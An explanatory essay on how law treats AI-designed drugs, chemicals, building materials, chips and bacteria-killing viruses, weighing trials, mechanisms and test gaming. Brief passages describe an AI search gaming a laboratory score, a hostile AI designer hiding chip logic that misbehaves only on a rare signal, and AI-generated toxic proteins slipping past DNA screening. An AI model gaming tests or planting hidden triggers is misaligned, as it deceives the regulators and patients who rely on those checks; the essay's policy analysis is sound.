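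Enterololin doesn't fit Jeannot's prediction so far. The AI model DiffDock proposed the target, and graduate student Denise Catacutan led much of the laboratory work that confirmed it. Any microbiologist can follow the reasoning from the resistant bacteria to the target without knowing anything about DiffDock. Future explanations may be harder to follow. If one involved hundreds of interacting proteins, biologists could still test its predictions one by one and become confident in it, but they would probably need the AI again to work out what it implied for a new patient.

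## What the rules require today, and what each view would change

Few laws require that anyone be able to explain how a product works, and hardly any require a maker to say whether an AI system designed it. The evidence a maker must provide depends mostly on the kind of product. A drug needs trials in people before it goes on sale. A new industrial chemical needs test results in Europe and a notice to the government in the United States. A new factory process may not need permission at all.

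### Drugs

Since 1962, American companies have had to prove with well-controlled studies that a drug works, however they found the molecule. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance, covers AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, such as a model whose predictions let a company run fewer animal studies. It explicitly excludes AI used in drug discovery.

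So a company that picks a molecule with a neural network doesn't have to account for the network. If the company uses another network to predict that the molecule won't damage the liver, and submits the prediction as evidence, the FDA recommends that it define the question the model answers, assess the risk of relying on the model, and test the model in proportion to that risk.

The guidance leaves out discovery, which makes sense if a trial tests the molecule and its origin doesn't matter, as Alex John London's argument implies. But it also gives companies no reason to report how they ran the search, which a regulator would need to know to look for test gaming.

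The recommendations aren't binding, and the FDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still lists them as a draft. The agency's next plans don't cover discovery either. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* that the FDA's drug centre has added guidance on AI-based software in manufacturing and clinical investigations to its list for the year.

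European rules are similar. The European Medicines Agency's (EMA) 2024 reflection paper on AI covers drug discovery but treats it as usually low risk, because a poor model mostly hurts the company that relied on it. If results from discovery become part of the evidence for approval, they have to meet the usual standards. European product information has a section on how a drug works, which companies fill in if the mechanism is known. In January 2026 the FDA published ten principles, written by its officials and the EMA, for using AI in drug development.

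The FDA has had three heads in 2026. Marty Makary, who promoted AI inside the agency, resigned in May. Kyle Diamantas replaced him as acting commissioner and resigned with effect from 4 December. Sara Brenner is next, also as acting commissioner, according to *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026). In November, the White House withdrew its nominee for the permanent job, according to AP's *White House pulls FDA nominee Heidi Overton after wavering support* (2026).

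The chief AI officer left as well. Tala Fakhouri, named in the 2025 draft as the drug centre's contact, said in Bilodeau's *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (2026) that it was unclear who now led the agency's AI work. AP's *FDA fills four senior roles* (2026) reports that the drug and vaccine centres, whose staff review applications, have had permanent heads since September. So the turnover may delay guidance on AI more than it affects decisions on particular drugs. A new commissioner can change how much evidence the agency accepts as satisfying the statute, but not the statute itself.

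### When a known mechanism replaces a large trial

In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby whose liver couldn't clear ammonia from his blood because of a fault in one gene. They used a gene editor built for his particular mutation, which hardly anyone else has, so they couldn't run a randomized trial.

Under the FDA's February 2026 draft on such treatments, *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework*, a developer has to identify the specific fault that causes the disease, and the therapy has to act on that fault or something close to it. The developer also needs to know how the disease develops without treatment, confirm that the therapy hit its target, and show that patients got better. The legal standard for approval stays the same, but one small controlled study can meet it if other evidence, including evidence about the mechanism, backs it up. The known course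 of the disease in untreated patients can stand in for a placebo group.

The draft goes further for gene editors. Once the FDA has approved an editor for some mutations in a gene, the company can add versions for mutations that no patient in the trial had. It must show in the laboratory that each new version edits the right place, and check for edits elsewhere in the DNA. Knowing the mechanism lets doctors treat patients outside the tested range, whereas with an unexplained drug, a large trial makes up for not knowing the mechanism.

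A simple calculation shows why this can be reasonable. Suppose a small study is ten times as likely to show a clear improvement when a therapy works as when it doesn't. If the therapy corrects a known genetic fault and experts already gave it a 70% chance of working, a clear improvement raises that to about 96%. An ordinary drug entering trials has about a 7% chance of working, and the same result raises it only to about 43%.

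This reasoning can fail, as it did in the CAST trial, where heart drugs suppressed extra heartbeats but didn't save lives. Inferring benefit from mechanism is unusually secure when a single broken gene causes a disease, because people with a working copy don't get it. The inference becomes less secure as the framework spreads to other diseases. According to RAPS's *Pharma industry wants clarity on plausible mechanism program*, the draft drew 154 comments, and several groups wanted it to cover diseases that are not ultra-rare.

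Friends of Cancer Research's *US FDA's plausible mechanism framework may exclude patients it aims to help* reports that patient groups want the framework to cover therapies that slow a disease, as well as those with dramatic effects. This is understandable, but a slower decline is hard to recognise without a comparison group. If untreated patients lose anywhere from 5 to 15 points a year on some scale, a patient who loses 6 on the therapy may have benefited a lot or not at all.

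### One trial or two

The FDA's leaders have also given mechanisms more weight for common diseases. Arnold & Porter's *FDA advances a plausible mechanism framework for rare disease drug development* (2026) describes an article in which Makary and a colleague said the agency would by default ask for one well-controlled study plus confirmatory evidence. The FDA issued revised draft guidance in June. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA issues revised draft guidance on demonstrating substantial evidence of effectiveness* (2026), confirmatory evidence can include information about the mechanism, results from related drugs and data from early trials.

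This gives a company a reason to explain how its drug works, since an explanation might save it a second trial. Zittrain would presumably welcome the incentive. London's examples suggest caution, because trials later contradicted surgeons' and oncologists' explanations.

Suppose 400 useless drugs reach their final trials, and each trial wrongly shows a benefit one time in forty. About ten would pass a single trial by chance, but probably none would pass two. To match the second trial, confirmatory evidence would have to weed out 39 of every 40 useless drugs. A plausible mechanism can't do that, since most drugs that fail in trials presumably had one. An experiment that would probably have failed if the mechanism were wrong might come closer. The FDA wants strong confirmatory evidence from a reliable source, so a lot depends on how reviewers apply that standard.

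Dropping the second trial saves money and requires fewer volunteers. But companies often run the two trials at the same time, so dropping one may not bring the drug to patients much sooner.

### Should AI-designed drugs get shorter trials?

AI may increase the number of drugs waiting for trials, and so the pressure to cut the trials down. If finding a molecule and testing it in the laboratory takes five years and the trials take seven, making the first part ten times faster cuts the total from 12 years to 7.5, of which seven are trials.

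In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, the law professor Wendy Netter Epstein and the drug developer Sarfaraz Niazi expect companies to ask for shorter or smaller trials, and sometimes for none. They think these requests are occasionally justified. For example, laboratory methods can compare a biosimilar, a near copy of an existing biological medicine, so closely with the original that another trial in patients may add little. But Epstein and Niazi say a hypothetical Alzheimer's drug aimed at a target that nobody has tried in people would need a real trial. They argue that every requirement should come with a statement of the uncertainty it is meant to resolve.

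The rule seems sensible, but it helps AI-designed drugs less than the biosimilar example suggests. A biosimilar trial can be redundant because the original drug has already passed its own trials, whereas a newly invented molecule has no original. Under the same rule, an unexplained drug would need at least as much testing as an explained one, because it leaves more uncertainty.

The best argument for shorter trials is that patients die while waiting for drugs that would have saved them. If a drug would save 2,000 lives a year, each year of delay means 2,000 more deaths, and regulators rarely get blamed for them because nobody knows which patients the drug would have saved. This is a good reason to start trials sooner, run them with more patients at once and use interim results, but a weaker reason to skip them, because most new drugs don't work and nobody can tell in advance which do.

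Epstein and Niazi also want companies to check their prediction models against what happened to real patients, not only against other models. Checking models only against each other raises the independence problem from the arithmetic of test gaming, which could also arise inside the regulator. According to Bilodeau, FDA staff use a language model called Elsa to write and summarise reports, and the agency plans to use AI more in its reviews. If a model closely related to the FDA's had designed the drug under review, both might miss the same problem.

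### Chemicals and materials

Under the European Union's REACH regulation, in force since 2007, anyone who makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and provide data on it before selling it. The required tests get more demanding as the tonnage rises. At one tonne they include a check for damage to bacterial DNA. At ten tonnes companies usually add a 28-day animal study, and at 100 tonnes a 90-day one. A long-term cancer study is normally considered only at 1,000 tonnes, and then only if there are other signs of danger.

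Suppose each house's insulation contains 2 kg of a new AI-designed binder. The maker could insulate 499 houses a year without registering the binder, and nearly 5,000 without running the 28-day study. A cancer study would not normally be considered until the binder was going into 500,000 houses a year. Tonnage is a rough stand-in for how many people a chemical reaches, and it is a poor one for substances that work in tiny amounts, which a search for efficient designs might well favour.

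The US Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) puts more of the work on the government. A company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it makes or imports a chemical that isn't on the official list. It must send the safety data it holds, but the act sets no minimum tests, so some notices contain hardly any toxicity data. EPA staff then estimate the danger partly from similar chemicals. Until 2016, a company could go ahead if the agency did nothing within the review period, a default that Congress had abolished for drugs in 1962. Congress now requires the EPA to reach a finding on the risk of each new chemical, and lets it order tests.

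Neither law requires companies to say who or what designed a chemical, or how it works. The laws differ in how well they would handle an unusual chemical. Estimating toxicity from similar chemicals is least reliable for a structure unlike anything on the list, and an AI search may target such structures. REACH relies less on these estimates, although it also lets companies use evidence from similar substances instead of testing.

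Both laws are about poisoning and pollution, so neither would have stopped high-alumina cement, which was dangerous because it got weaker. Building codes deal with that kind of danger. Most list the cements that builders may use. In much of the United States, local officials can accept something else if the applicant shows that it is at least as good in strength, fire resistance and durability, among other things. Durability is hard to show for a mix that nobody has used for long, but an official may find it hard to refuse a persuasive engineer who has 28-day test results.

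### Chips and factory processes

Before selling a new phone in the United States, its maker must have a laboratory measure its radio emissions and a certification body approve it. The laboratory checks how much power the phone sends out, how much leaks into other frequencies and how much reaches the user's body. In Europe, makers can usually declare that they meet the standards themselves. Nobody reviews the layout of the chip in either place, but the measurements detect most of the problems a regulator would worry about, however strange the layout looks.

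Industrial processes get the least general review, but the American federal rule on process safety is one of the few existing rules that come close to requiring an explanation. Since 1992 it has applied to plants that hold large amounts of certain dangerous chemicals, where an unexpected reaction could kill people nearby. The employer must write down the chemistry of the process, the safe limits for things like temperature and pressure, and what would happen outside those limits. It must also carry out its own safety review before starting up a new plant. No official has to approve the result, but a company would struggle to write the document if its AI-designed process involved reactions that nobody understood.

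In Europe, operators of the sites with the most dangerous stocks of chemicals must send the authorities a safety report before starting up. For a process that uses none of the listed chemicals, the main controls are pollution permits, where they apply, and an employer's general duty to keep workers safe.

### What each view would change

People who think passing tests is enough would leave drug law mostly alone, since it already allows unexplained drugs. They would probably object to letting evidence of a drug's mechanism replace a second trial for common diseases. London's rule of sticking to tested uses, which he proposed for software, would be a bigger change than it sounds if applied strictly to medicine, because American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for uses the FDA never reviewed, and very often do.

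Zittrain's balance sheet would need something like a new entry on existing forms. Companies already state on US drug labels when a mechanism is unknown, but chemical registrations and building approvals have no equivalent. Getting someone to pay for the explanations would be harder. The FDA can order a company to study a suspected danger after approval, but it would probably need a new law to order a study just to find out how a drug works.

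People who worry about test gaming would want the information that the FDA's 2025 draft leaves out. A company could report on one page how many candidates its search scored, what the score measured, and which of the final tests measured something else. The rule should apply to any large automatic search, not only to "AI drugs", because that term has no agreed definition. Companies would object that the score is a trade secret, but regulators already keep many trade secrets confidential. The number of candidates is easier to fudge, since a generative model may in effect reject millions of molecules that it never outputs.

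### Four cases

The three views are easier to compare when applied to particular artifacts. The table and the verdicts after it are inferences from arguments by London, Zittrain, Yudkowsky and others, none of whom has endorsed these conclusions. The table compares the artifacts by how many people they reach at once, whether their use can be reversed, whether tests cover real use and whether the designer can be trusted.

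| Artifact | How many people does it reach at once? | Can people undo its use? | Do tests cover real use? | Can people trust the designer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic for dying patients | A few, in hospital | They can stop the drug, but not reverse resistance | Partly, in dishes and animals | It has no aims, but may have gamed a laboratory score |
| Concrete for housing | Thousands of households | Only by rebuilding | Strength yes, slow decay no | It has no aims, but its score ignored ageing |
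| Radio chip | Millions of phone owners | Often, by update or recall | Almost completely | Gaming would show up on a test bench |
| Virus that attacks bacteria | One patient, or a whole region after release | Not after release | Partly in a patient, hardly at all outdoors | It depends on who used the model, and for what |

Suppose an infection kills 80 of every 100 patients and no approved drug works. A new antibiotic found by AI has a 30% chance of halving those deaths, and its side effects kill two patients in 100. Treating 100 people would save 12 on average and kill two. If the infection killed only one patient in 100, the same drug would save 0.15 on average and kill two.

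All three views would allow the drug for dying patients, and American law already does. A doctor can ask the FDA for permission to use an unapproved drug when a patient has a life-threatening illness and no good alternative. London's followers would press for a randomized trial as soon as there were enough patients. People worried about gaming would want the drug tested on human cells and live animals, in case the molecule just kills everything in the dish.

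The views differ when doctors want to give the drug to people with milder infections. A good trial would satisfy London. Zittrain would want someone to work out the mechanism before millions of people take the drug, partly to help doctors spot resistance.

London's approach gives little guidance on the concrete, because no trial covers fifty years. Zittrain would care most about how much depends on the concrete, and someone worried about gaming would suspect that a search scored on early strength had sacrificed durability.

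In practice all of them could accept the same plan. If the mix uses familiar ingredients in familiar proportions, builders can treat it like any other new mix. If it contains something unfamiliar, they can start with uses where a failure would hurt nobody, design in spare strength, and age test slabs ahead of the buildings. They should also limit how fast its use grows. If a builder uses it in 100 houses in the first year and doubles that number every year, 3,100 houses will contain it after five years and 102,300 after ten. A fault that shows up in year ten would then affect 33 times as many homes as one that shows up in year five.

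All three views would let a company sell the radio chip. Suppose an engineer tests ten chips from different batches at 1,000 frequencies, ten temperatures and five supply voltages. At a hundredth of a second each, those 500,000 measurements would take under an hour and a half, plus the time to heat and cool the chips. No drug trial covers the conditions of use nearly as fully. The test would also catch most designs that exploited a flaw in the simulator, because the real chip wouldn't match the prediction.

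Zittrain would probably rank the chip near the bottom of the things to explain. Someone who feared a hostile designer might reasonably ask for more explanation if the AI had also designed the chip's digital logic, because logic can be designed to misbehave only when it receives a rare signal, and no set of measurements could try every signal. A designer would have far fewer ways to hide anything in a passive piece of metal.

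Using the virus on one hospital patient is much like using the antibiotic, and the FDA would regulate it as a medicine. Doctors have given patients natural bacteria-killing viruses for about a century. Spraying it on fields is different because it multiplies wherever it finds the bacterium it infects, and nobody can recall it. A trial in patients wouldn't measure what it does to soil or to other people, just as counting deaths among inoculated Bostonians missed the neighbours they infected.

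Explaining the virus looks feasible. Natural viruses of this kind have about 5,400 letters of DNA, and the AI-designed ones are more than 90% similar to existing ones, so fewer than about 540 letters differ. Biologists could change those letters back, one at a time or in groups, and see what each does. They could also test the virus against hundreds of strains of bacteria to see which ones it kills. Zittrain and the people who want stricter checks would both insist on these tests before any release. London's rule of sticking to tested uses would also rule out release for now, since nobody has tested it.

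Trust depends on the people as much as the software. Scientific American reports that the researchers used a model that had not been trained on viruses that infect plants or animals, but that such safety measures were largely voluntary. The model is open to anyone, and others have already adapted it. One check applies to the DNA itself, whoever designed it. Many of the specialist suppliers that laboratories order DNA from compare each order with known dangerous sequences. In 2025 Microsoft found that AI-generated versions of toxic proteins could get past this screening, and the suppliers' software needed patches. The screening looked for resemblance to known threats, so it was weakest against unfamiliar sequences that did the same harm.
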